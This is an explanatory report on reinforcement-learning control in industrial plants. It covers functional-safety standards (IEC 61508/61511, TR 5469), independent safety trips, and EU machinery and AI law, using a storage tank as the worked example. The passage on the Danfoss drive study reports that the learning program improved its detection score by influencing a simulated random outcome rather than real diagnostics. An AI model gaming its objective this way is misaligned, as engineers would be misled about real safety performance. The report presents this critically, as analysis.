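| Bounds | Rule-based limits on the AI; level kept within 5% of its target | Not disclosed |
| Fallback | Operators can stop the AI and return to normal control; alarms and interlocks stay active | The plant's existing safety functions; no account of how control returns to operators |
| Duration | 35-day trial in 2022; over four years of operation by 2026 | Announced in October 2025; running time not disclosed |
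| Results | 40% less steam than under manual control | 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, as initial figures |
| Also not disclosed | Numerical valve limits; number of trips, interlock activations and later operator stops | The same, and the baseline for the savings |

The Yokkaichi record is encouraging. The policy kept working as outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the year, and an ENEOS manager reports no problems related to the model in four years. But this evidence comes from the vendor and its customer, and neither has published how often the column's protection had to act before and after the change, which is the most important figure for safety.

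The companies' accounts also differ on how well the policy handled changes to the plant. Yokogawa (2023) lists as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. According to the later customer story, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Both could be true if the old version would still have worked or if the accounts refer to different shutdowns. Either way, the four years of operation are evidence about more than one version of the policy.

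CISA and its partners are more cautious about direct control than these companies. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. At Yokkaichi, operators only monitor. The agencies also want every AI-run process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control when it crosses defined thresholds. Yokkaichi has such a fallback, but it depends on people who can still adjust two valves by hand every 15 minutes. After four years without that work, they would need regular practice.

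### How much reliability an owner may claim

An owner who gives a policy direct control has to estimate how often it will place a demand on the safety instrumented system. Clause 8.2.2 of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003) doesn't allow that estimate to assume a dangerous failure rate lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 0.088 failures a year, for a control system that doesn't conform to the standard. The 2016 edition keeps this figure, and HSE also uses it.

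Engineers dispute this clause at almost every risk analysis, according to Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and serves on the American committee for the standard. He concedes the figure is pessimistic, since it would mean ten dangerous failures a year at a plant with 100 control loops. He defends it anyway, partly because plants often let staff switch a loop to manual or alter it without a formal review. Claiming a lower failure rate would also make the loop a SIL 1 safety function.

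Marszal's concession is based on experience with conventional loops, whose hardware seldom fails. A learned controller can also calculate the wrong action while all its hardware is working, and industry has no comparable record of how often that happens. The controller's owner may therefore have to assume a failure rate well above 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The general standard has a similar rule in clause 7.5.2.4 of IEC 61508-1. According to a 2005 IEC summary reproduced in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*, an owner who wants to avoid treating a control system as safety-related must assume a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour, demonstrate that the system fails no more often than assumed, determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and keep it separate from every safety-related system. Keeping the system separate and assuming a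 high failure rate are no harder for a learned controller than for a PID loop, but determining the failure modes of a neural network is much harder.

Demonstrating the rate also takes a long time. If a controller runs for T years without a demand, the usual 95% upper bound on its demand rate is about 3/T per year. Even if the Yokkaichi column had never tripped in four years, the bound would be 0.75 demands a year, more than eight times the cap. The calculation also assumes that neither the policy nor the plant changed.

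Ordinary control functions can sometimes count as protection too. In Kenexis's example, a furnace heats liquid flowing through tubes, which can burst if the flow stops. The safety instrumented system would put out the flame, but restarting the furnace is slow and expensive, so many plants program the ordinary control system to turn the flame down to a minimum first. Under clause 9.3.2 of the current IEC 61511, an owner may count such a function as reducing the risk by at most a factor of ten, provided they document it, test it and keep it independent of whatever caused the problem.

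Suppose the tank's learned controller would cause one demand a year on the trip, and the ordinary control system contains a simple, separately tested rule that overrides the policy and shuts the inlet when the level is high. Full credit for this rule, a factor of ten, would reduce demands on the trip to 0.1 a year. The trip's permitted probability of failure would then return from 0.0005 to 0.005, which is SIL 2. The credit would apply to bad commands from the policy, but not to a stuck gauge if the rule read the same gauge.

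### Keeping control and protection independent

A fault in a shared part can cause a demand and disable the protection at once, as the stuck gauge did at Buncefield. Suppose the tank's controller and trip share one level gauge, and it sticks at a low reading once in 20 years. Because the reading is low, the policy keeps filling the tank and the trip doesn't act. The tank could then overflow 0.05 times a year, a hundred times the tolerable rate, however reliable the trip's logic and valve are.

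The IEC allows some sharing. Under clause 11.2.10 of the 2003 edition, a device that belongs to a safety function may not also serve normal control if its failure would cause a demand on that function, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Designers most often want to share sensors and valves. For the tank, a second gauge and valve cost little compared with doing the analysis and accepting the remaining risk. The second gauge should preferably work on a different principle, since two identical gauges may clog or misread a new liquid in the same way.

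Power supplies need the same attention. A trip valve with a spring that closes it when power fails will stop the inflow in a blackout. If the valve needs power to close, a blackout can disable both the controller and the trip, so the IEC requires the system to detect the loss of power and have a backup supply. HSE extends the principle to cable routes, buildings and maintenance procedures. For example, a technician who calibrates both gauges with the same faulty instrument can cause both layers to fail.

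A network connection can carry a fault, or an attacker, from the learned controller to the trip. The IEC allows the two systems to exchange operating information as long as this doesn't compromise the safety function. The learned controller may therefore read the trip's level measurement, but its computer should not be able to change the 1.95 m threshold or switch the trip off. CISA and its partners similarly prefer sending data out of the plant's control network to giving an AI system permanent access to it.

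The learned controller and the safety trip can also depend on the same tank model, which is easy to overlook. If engineers use that model both to train the policy and to calculate the trip threshold, an error in it affects both. A model that understates the pump's capacity would produce a policy that closes the inlet too late and a trip threshold too close to the brim. Measuring the fastest rise in level on the real tank would reveal the error.

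### Performing the safety function

There is a case for giving a learned system the safety function itself. A fixed threshold sometimes shuts down a plant that is in no danger, and a learned system might avoid some of those shutdowns by weighing several readings. It might also help where no simple safe state exists, as in a reaction that needs continued cooling and stirring.

However, no independent layer would then remain to stop the policy's mistakes, and the owner would have to show that the policy meets a SIL. At 0.1 demands a year, the tank needs a trip that fails less than once in 200 demands. To be 95% confident of that, an engineer would need about 600 representative demands without a failure. A simulator can generate 600 demands easily, but they count only as far as they resemble real ones. An ordinary trip compares one measurement with one threshold, so an engineer who tests it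 at that threshold also knows how its logic will respond at higher levels.

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the manufacturer Hitachi have tried to make a learned function dependable by adding checks around it. In Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, a policy moved a simulated robot arm that had to carry a workpiece to a target without hitting anyone who entered its workspace. The researchers listed the ways the AI could fail and added protective, monitoring and checking measures, which they collectively call a safety envelope.

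In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure increased the share that ended safely, and the full envelope did better than any single measure. It also intervened in some scenarios that the policy would have completed safely alone. Fraunhofer IKS judged the lost productivity acceptable, but it published neither the safety rate nor the success rate, so outsiders can't compare the result with SIL. Fraunhofer IKS's product sheet *Safety Layer for Learning-based Controllers* describes a layer that changes only unsafe actions. It promises statistical guarantees but also gives no test results.

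CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. One reason they give is that such models produce plausible falsehoods, which doesn't apply to a policy that outputs valve positions. But they also doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and their guidance covers reinforcement learning. The guidance is voluntary and isn't a complete ban, since the agencies also list keeping equipment in a known safe state among the tasks of small models in modern controllers.

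The policy would not improve the tank's trip, because closing a valve at 1.95 m requires no prediction or trade-off between aims, and a level switch can do it. The policy can still deliver whatever savings learned control offers by moving the inlet valve, with the independent trip able to override it.

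## What functional safety standards require of learned software

Another advantage of an ordinary trip over a learned one is that engineers already have an accepted way to show that its software is good enough. Part 3 of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, describes this method. The second edition, from 2010, is still current, and a third is close to publication. Both editions are easier to apply to hand-written code than to a trained network.

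### Confidence through documented work

Valves and relays fail at random as they age, so engineers can estimate their failure rates from records of similar parts. Software doesn't age, but if a programmer enters the tank's trip threshold as 2.95 m instead of 1.95 m, every copy of the trip fails on every demand until someone corrects the number. The standards call this a systematic failure. A second, identical trip would not help. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) explains that identical channels tend to fail in the same way under the same conditions.

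IEC 61508 relies on how software is developed, because a new program has no known failure rate. The contents list of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the new Part 3, gives the order of work. Developers specify the safety requirements and plan how they will validate the software. They design its architecture, choose languages and tools, write the code, and test the modules separately and then together. They then combine the software with its hardware and validate the result against the requirements. Developers document each phase so that an assessor can check the records.

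The requirements have to be specific. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* reproduces the list that IEC 61511 prescribes for process plants. For the tank's trip, the entries would include the safe state (inlet closed), the trip point (1.95 m), the response time (2 s), the SIL and the interval between tests. The list also includes the assumed sources and rate of demands on the trip, so an owner who replaces a PID loop with a learned controller must revisit the trip's specification even if the trip itself does not change.

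Traceability links these documents. A reviewer can follow the requirement to close the valve at 1.95 m to one comparison in the code and to tests at, say, 1.94, 1.95 and 1.96 m. The reviewer can also trace a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it, and question any line without one.

Part 3 also contains tables of techniques, such as coding standards, static analysis and testing. The tables grade each technique by SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended", so a SIL 3 function calls for more rigorous work than a SIL 1 function. These techniques make faults less likely and give an assessor evidence to examine, but they do not prove that the software is free of faults.

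### Where a trained network does not fit

ISO and IEC addressed learned software in a technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged under the same title (2024). The report describes several ways in which trained networks do not fit the process above.

The first concerns the specification. In machine learning, the training data and the quantity that training optimises replace a written description of behaviour. For the tank's policy, these are the simulated runs and the reward. An engineer can still write the requirement "keep the level below 1.90 m", but can't trace it to particular weights in the network.

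Protective measures are also hard to separate from the rest of a neural network. In ordinary software, a developer can add a check for a stuck valve and test that check on its own. Adding simulated runs with a stuck valve to a network's training changes weights that also determine what it does in other situations. This could weaken a response that an earlier test had confirmed, so the developer has to repeat the earlier tests.

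Coverage measures are also much less informative for a network. In ordinary software, a tester counts the statements and branches that the tests have executed, so an untested branch for high levels is easy to spot. A network runs mostly the same multiplications and additions whatever the readings are, with few or no branches. A single test at 1.20 m can therefore execute every statement and score 100% without checking the valve position at 1.89 m.

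An annex of TR 5469 reviews each row of Part 3's tables, treating the software that runs a network separately from the trained model. Most of the techniques work for that software, but for the model, coding standards are "very difficult" to apply and formal proof is "hardly possible" for a whole application. An assessor could therefore approve every line of the program without knowing whether the model's weights are adequate.

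Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, concludes that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose internal workings resist analysis. Statistical testing is a possible alternative, but specialists disagree about using it for safety software. Omron, which makes safety components, argues that AI cannot count as deterministic for functional safety, because engineers cannot find faults in a network's hidden layers. This argument conflates determinism with predictability. A network with frozen weights and no deliberate randomness always gives the same output for the same readings, so engineers can repeat a test or replay an incident, but they can't easily predict its output for readings they haven't tried.

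### The second edition's row on AI

The second edition lists AI in its table of software architecture techniques, in a row called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, the table makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

A developer who uses a technique marked "not recommended" has to justify the choice during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. The row's title also refers to correcting faults, which is narrower than AI in general. People in the field often describe the row as a ban, which overstates the restriction. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022), for example, refers to an industry where AI "was previously forbidden", and Klüver and colleagues write that traditional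 requirements do not permit AI in safety circuits.

However, deleting the row would do little for a learned trip, because its developer would still lack a traceable specification and a useful coverage measure. *Artificial intelligence for safety critical system* (Perez Cerrolaza et al., 2023) attributes the standards' reluctance to these deeper problems with specification, design, testing and validation.

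### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 offers a way to sort the possible cases. It first asks what the AI is for, and defines six usage levels.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automatic decisions | A network that decides when to close the trip valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network that tells maintenance staff the trip's sensor is drifting |
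| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A program that works out the logic of the trip |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A program that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The learned controller on the inlet valve |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A network on a separate computer that forecasts orders |

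The other axis is the technology class, which depends on how far engineers can show that the software has the properties needed for safety. For class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. For class II, they cover only part of the work, but developers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

The class depends on how well people can analyse the software, regardless of how it was produced. If a learning algorithm's only output were a trip threshold for the tank, an engineer could check that number against the rise rate and the valve's closing time, and treat the result as class I. A deep network with thousands of weights is more likely to be class II or III. Developers can sometimes move to a lower class by extracting a rule from a network and rewriting it as ordinary software.

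For class II software at levels A1 to C, developers combine existing risk-reduction concepts with extra measures for testing, monitoring and system design. For class III software at those levels, TR 5469 provides no adequate methods. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, because separation from the software protects the safety function.

According to a footnote in the scheme, learning must finish before the software goes into use at levels A1 to C, and learning during operation is possible only at level D. A controller that keeps retraining itself as the pump wears therefore cannot be used at level C, even if it would otherwise belong there. Its behaviour would drift from what engineers tested.

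Ladkin argues that the scheme's model of AI doesn't suit control at all. In his reading, TR 5469 describes a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it to make a prediction. An adaptive controller instead sends commands to actuators and may revise its own configuration. His objection assumes that the output must be a prediction, but prediction is only an example, and a frozen policy fits the description if a valve command can count as an output. The objection is more persuasive for controllers that learn in operation. Ladkin also notes that a technical report gives guidance, not binding requirements, although courts may treat it as evidence of good practice.

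### The learned controller and the learned trip

The tank's learned controller, which is backed by an independent trip, belongs at level C. TR 5469 gives almost the same example for that level, a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. If the policy is class II, its developer needs supporting evidence for the demand rate. The scheme offers no accepted way to produce that evidence for a class III policy.

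The owner can avoid the problem by assuming nothing about the policy. In the worst case, the policy would constantly push the tank toward overflow, and every dangerous failure of the trip would cause one. The trip would then work in continuous mode. To keep overflows to 0.0005 a year, it could have at most 0.0005 / 8,760 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is in the SIL 3 band. The tank would then meet the overflow target even if the policy made it useless. The owner would also have to show that the valve could withstand being operated that often. With this evidence, the owner would have a good case for placing the controller at level D, since no claim about the trip would depend on the controller.

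A learned trip would be at level A1, the most demanding. TR 5469 gives a comparable example, a warehouse robot that carries materials and must stop before it hits someone. A neural network estimates distances from camera images. Ordinary software converts the estimates into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation and stops the motor if it finds one. TR 5469 places the network at A1, class II.

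That classification requires developers to define a correct output for each image, decide which conditions the tests must cover, show that combinations of conditions cause no unexpected behavior, and set in advance when testing may stop. The example is illustrative and includes no measured failure rate. A trip that reads only a few levels and flows would have far fewer possible inputs to test than one that reads camera images, but its developer would still have to meet the same requirements.

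### A tool that designs a safety function

Reinforcement learning can also help engineers design a safety function without running the plant. Hasrat, Kang and Graulund (2025), in *Safe Failure Fraction Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems*, tried this with a Danfoss motor drive. The drive's safety function, Safe Torque Off, cuts the power that makes the motor turn. Two separate channels can carry it out, and a diagnostic block checks both for faults.

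The design had to reach SIL 3, which in this case required a safe failure fraction of at least 90%. This is the share of failures that are either safe or detected:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_S stands for safe failures, λ_DD for dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, and λ_DU for dangerous failures that they miss. Hasrat and colleagues left out safe failures, so their fraction is the share of dangerous failures detected.

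Researchers modelled each part of a motor drive as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks attached. A model checker then examined the possible sequences of events and confirmed, for instance, that the motor stops within 28 milliseconds once the diagnostics detect a fault. To keep the number of states manageable, the researchers limited this check to 100 minutes of simulated time. They then used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to find a strategy for the diagnostic block over 10,000 simulated minutes. The block detected 185 of 381 faults (about 49%) without the strategy and 290 of 319 (90.9%) with it.

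The improvement is little evidence of how a real drive would perform. In the model, a random choice between 0 and 1 determines whether the diagnostics detect a fault, and the learning program could influence that choice. It learned to choose "detected" more often, which a physical circuit can't do. Better detection on a real drive would need a different test signal, sensor or comparison, and the model contains none of these. The objective rewarded a detection rate close to 90% rather than the highest possible rate, which probably explains why the result was just above the target. The check of the drive's timing and sequence of actions is more useful, though it applies only to the model.

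Used this way, the learning program is a development tool at level B1. If Danfoss installed the learned strategy in the drive, the strategy would become part of a block that cuts power to the motor, and would move to A1. Klüver and colleagues' example is closer to B2. Their small neural network takes a developer's ratings of how well a system meets various requirements, then suggests which SIL the system could achieve and explains why, but a person still makes the decision.

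### The third edition

The new edition of IEC 61508 will include the technology classes. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4 adds definitions for them. BSI, Britain's national standards body, published the draft of Part 1 for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Its scope applies the standard to class I software and, in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software.

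The scope excludes class III software. A note allows SIL to apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, so a computer could have a SIL rating while the class III network on it had none. A developer therefore could not use IEC 61508 to show that a class III network is fit to perform a safety function, but the exclusion does not prohibit such networks. The network could still run the tank's inlet valve as ordinary control, with a conventional trip behind it.

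In its notice for the draft of Part 3, BSI says that the standard applies to class I, then lists classes II and III without saying whether it applies to them. Read alone, the notice could mean that the standard covers class III, which would conflict with Part 1.

Voting on the final drafts of Part 1, Part 3 and Part 7 closed on 13 November 2026, but their catalogue entries list neither a result nor a publication date. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). IEC's summary of the final draft of Part 1 (2026) confirms that the scope still contains a clarification on AI and software technology classes. The summary doesn't reproduce the wording, so it is too early to say whether the exclusion of class III has survived unchanged.

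According to the same summary, the changes on AI, human factors and security are limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. Readers who need detailed rules on training a network will have to look in TS 22440. Some of the changes to Part 3 will still affect learned software. New requirements for development tools would apply to a program like the one in the Danfoss study, and new requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) would apply to a retrained class II network. Part 3 also covers "data driven systems" in a separate annex from software that engineers configure with data, such as a table of trip thresholds. The IEC's summary doesn't define "data driven systems", so it isn't clear whether the annex covers trained networks.

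### The specification for class II software

TS 22440 is meant to turn the advice in TR 5469 into something developers can follow and assessors can check. It has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. According to BSI's notice on the guidance part, *Artificial intelligence*, it covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI that helps design or verify safety functions. These correspond, in order, to the learned trip, the learned controller with its independent trip, and the drive study. Experts from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety are writing the specification together.

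The specification was still in development in 2026. The committee-stage comment and voting period on its examples of application closed on 10 April, and an undated BSI notice presents the guidance as a proposal for new work. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 already refers readers to the first part of the specification. If that edition is published before the requirements in the first part are ready, it will cover class II software, but developers will not have the extra requirements they need to claim conformity.

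### Standards for particular industries

Most plant owners work with a standard written for their own industry. IEC 61511 applies to process plants such as the one with the storage tank. It refers developers who write safety software in a general-purpose programming language to IEC 61508, so a learned trip would face the problems described above. In June 2026 the IEC issued all its parts together as *Functional safety* (2026). The listing doesn't identify any technical changes, and the new date alone isn't evidence that the rules on AI have changed.

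Machine builders usually choose between ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061. As Klüver and colleagues explain, ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from PL a to PL e, the strictest. The required level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. IEC 62061 uses SIL 1 to SIL 3. The IEC's summary of the 2021 edition states that the standard is "not intended to limit or inhibit technological advancement", but that statement provides no method for assessing a neural network.

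The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work beside people. It relies on the two machinery standards for the reliability of those functions. For a robot arm like the one Abbas and colleagues trained, a speed limit that protects people therefore needs a monitoring function with a suitable performance level or SIL, rather than only a penalty in the reward.

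### Should learned parts stay out of safety functions?

For the tank, there is a strong case for keeping learned software out of the safety function. An assessor can understand a level switch in an afternoon, and its failures have little in common with those of the policy. A learned trip would take far more testing, and its owner would have to repeat much of that testing after retraining. Similarly, a draft amendment to the railway software standard, *Railway Applications*, would encourage developers to explore AI, but in areas that are not safety-critical.

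Critics reply that the same caution can block safer designs. Klüver and colleagues, whose group includes staff of the certifier TÜV Nord and the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, argue that AI could reduce dangerous errors through diversity. If one channel of a safety function uses a conventional program and the other a learned one, the two are less likely to share a fault. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* argues that allowing AI in systems under IEC 61508 would help with clean energy and sustainable cities. Those benefits are real, but they are not evidence that the safety functions themselves would be safer.

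The diversity argument is better, but the standards allow the design it needs. An owner could let a learned detector close the tank's inlet early, while the conventional trip still closes it at 1.95 m whatever the detector does. TR 5469 allows for this at level C, which includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical to the level of acceptable risk. The owner gets the extra protection but can't use it to justify a cheaper trip. On the tank, a false alarm causes only some missed deliveries. In a reaction that needs constant cooling, an unnecessary shutdown could be dangerous, so adding a detector would need more care.

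The critics' case is strongest where no conventional sensor can detect the hazard. A moving robot may need to recognise a person in a cluttered warehouse, and a fixed threshold on one measurement can't do that. If the standards provide no way to approve a learned function, the owner has to fence people out, slow the robot down or give up the application. Fences and low speeds are often safe, so even here the standards may reduce productivity more than safety.

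The required evidence could possibly be adjusted to the difficulty of the task, as a compromise. Klüver and colleagues describe a proposal called AI-SIL, which is based on the complexity of a system's inputs and the unpredictability of its outputs as well as the SIL. A network that reads three levels would then need less additional evidence than one that reads camera images. This seems sensible, but a scale for the amount of evidence is useful only once engineers agree on which evidence counts.

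### What has a certificate

There seems to be no published certificate for a reinforcement learning policy that performs a safety function in an industrial plant. The example that TR 5469 describes as certified is TensorRT, Nvidia software that converts a trained network into a form that runs efficiently on Nvidia processors. TR 5469 gives no certificate number, version, standard or SIL, so a developer would have to get the certificate before relying on the certification.

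TensorRT runs networks that other people have trained, so it is also not a learned component. A suitable certificate could support the claim that the tank's computer calculates the valve position correctly from the network's weights, but it would not be evidence that those weights keep the level below 1.90 m.

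## What European law requires of machines with learned control

A machine sold or first used in the European Union must meet legal requirements, although following a functional safety standard is usually voluntary. The main law for learned control is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The date in the original text was 14 January, but IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, lists a correction that changed it.

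Machinery is, roughly, an assembly of linked parts with a drive system, at least one moving part and a specific application. A storage tank's motor-driven pump fits that description, but the tank alone doesn't. If a supplier sells the pump, valves and controls together as a filling unit, the whole unit counts as machinery. An owner who builds the same unit for its own use has a manufacturer's duties.

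Before a machine goes on sale or into use, the manufacturer must assess its risks, design it to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III, document the work and attach the CE mark. For most machines, manufacturers carry out this conformity assessment themselves. Following a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, makes the assessment easier because the machine is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

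### Safety functions that learn

The rules are stricter for products listed in Part A of Annex I. Their manufacturers must always use a notified body, an independent organisation officially designated to assess them. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, though the notified body then assesses only the learning system. A machine builder who buys a component that has already passed this assessment doesn't have to repeat it.

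The manufacturer can ask the notified body to examine a sample of the design, to approve and monitor the company's quality system, or to examine one finished unit. The last option would suit a trip built for a single tank.

The European Union explains in the regulation's recitals that these systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems, which might considerably increase the probability and severity of harm. Conventional logic units for safety functions are in Part B, which is less strict. Manufacturers can certify these units without a notified body if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which discusses the regulation with the Commission.

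### Does a frozen network evolve?

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that engineers train in a simulator and install with frozen weights. The recitals exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense.

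Intertek (2025) favours an interpretation based on capability, under which a system trained before deployment still counts if its design lets it adapt its behaviour based on that learning. This covers almost every trained network if responding to new inputs is a form of adapting, but excludes frozen networks if adapting means changing the weights. Because these two reasonable interpretations give opposite answers for the same product, it is hard to accept the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) view that Annex I is clear as it stands.

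TR 5469 advises that learning finish before a network enters a safety function, but a developer who follows this advice ends up with a product whose legal category is unclear. The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide that could help. As of 11 November 2026, IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported that the Commission guide's editors had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions.

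Whether a learned trip sold as a logic unit falls under Part A may make little practical difference for now. If it falls outside Part A, it is still in Part B, where self-certification requires harmonised standards that cover it fully. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, reported in August that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the regulation. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026) says the Commission will cite existing standards with restrictions where they have gaps on subjects such as AI-based safety functions. The trip's manufacturer would therefore probably need a notified body either way.

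### Limits on learning

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III applies to all control systems, including a learned filling controller, and requires that errors in the control logic not lead to hazardous situations. With a learned controller on the tank, the manufacturer has to rely on the independent trip to meet this requirement. The European Union sets no permitted failure rate for such a trip, so the manufacturer has to derive one from the risk assessment, as in the earlier calculation that gave 0.005.

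The risk assessment must also set the limits of each safety function. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during learning. Suppose a trip that keeps learning raises its own threshold from 1.95 to 1.97 m to avoid needless shutdowns. The law forbids this change because the level can rise another 4 cm while the valve closes, reaching 2.01 m and overflowing the brim. Lowering the threshold to 1.93 m would not create an overflow hazard, so it would be allowed if the earlier shutdown caused no other danger.

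Control systems with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy must meet further requirements. They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. These two requirements could cover a filling controller that keeps learning, even though it performs no safety function.

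The manufacturer's original risk assessment must also cover the foreseeable hazards of planned changes to the machine, such as the supplier retraining the controller every year. An owner who makes a change the manufacturer did not plan takes on the manufacturer's duties if it is a "substantial modification", which creates a new hazard or increases a risk and makes certain new protective measures necessary. For example, an owner might replace the tank's PID loop with a policy that raises demands on the trip from 0.1 to one a year. If the owner then has to add a second level sensor and alter the safety control system to reach SIL 3, the change probably qualifies.

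### What the machine must record

Section 1.2.1 sets two recording requirements. Control systems in general must have a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine is sold or put into use, covering five years after each upload. In self-evolving systems, software that ensures a safety function must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and these data must be kept for a year. Both sets of records are kept so that a national authority can be shown, on a reasoned request, that the machine conforms.

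A learned trip would have to record enough to explain why it closed the valve or left it open. Because demands on the trip are rare, an owner who wants to estimate its reliability would need to keep operating records for much longer than a year.

### How machinery left the AI Act's direct regime

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include any AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, if the product laws listed in Annex I require a third-party conformity assessment of that product. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of the annex. For products under the laws in Section B, lawmakers write corresponding requirements into the product laws instead.

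*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The Act still sets the test for which AI systems are high-risk, but its duties for those systems no longer apply directly to machinery.

Article 3 requires the Commission to add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

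Article 3 also provides that, until the Machinery Regulation has its own harmonised standards or common specifications for high-risk AI, a system that complies with those adopted under the AI Act is presumed to conform to the corresponding requirements in Annex III. A notified body is still needed where Part A requires one. The presumption also depends on standards that are running late, and the European Union gives their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

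Only machinery was moved out of Section A, which still contains the laws on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres. These laws could be relevant to a tank of petrol. From 2 August 2028, the AI Act's duties will apply directly to high-risk AI systems covered by these laws.

### What counts as a safety component

The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act define a safety component differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, it is a physical or digital component that is meant to fulfil a safety function, is sold independently, and endangers people if it fails. The machine must also be able to function without it, or with a normal component in its place. The AI Act's definition doesn't require independent sale, so it can include software that a supplier builds into its own filling unit.

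The Digital Omnibus narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component because, according to Recital 7, the old wording risked classifying more AI as high-risk than was justified. A component now fulfils a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, convenience and similar purposes is not a safety component.

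However, suppliers can't avoid the law just by describing their product as an optimiser. The purpose they state determines whether the AI fulfils a safety function, but under Article 6(1b), AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component despite the exemption.

A learned controller that fills the tank to deliver more liquid with less energy has no safety purpose. If it wrongly keeps the inlet open, the independent trip should stop the flow, so the supplier can argue that a failure of the controller alone endangers nobody. The text doesn't specify whether other protective layers count in this judgement. The argument would be much weaker if there were no trip or if the trip shared the controller's gauge.

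Even then, the controller would probably not be high-risk, because this kind of filling unit isn't listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation and so needs no third-party assessment. This is odd for a controller that could spill petrol, but the classification depends on a list of products as well as on the danger. The manufacturer would still have to meet the general requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation.

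A learned overflow trip is easier to classify as a safety component because its whole purpose is to prevent harm. The main uncertainty is whether a frozen version counts as self-evolving.

| System on the tank | Assessment under the Machinery Regulation | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Learned filling controller with an independent trip | By the manufacturer | Probably not |
| Learned trip that keeps learning | By a notified body | Yes |
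| Learned trip with frozen weights, sold as a logic unit | By a notified body, unless it is outside Part A and harmonised standards cover it fully | Yes, if the law requires a notified body |
| Conventional trip, sold as a logic unit | By the manufacturer if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards | No, because it contains no AI |

### The dispute over the change

The European Union justifies the move by citing the specific nature of machinery and the possible overlap between the two laws. EUROGIP says a manufacturer should no longer have to assess a safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. It says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

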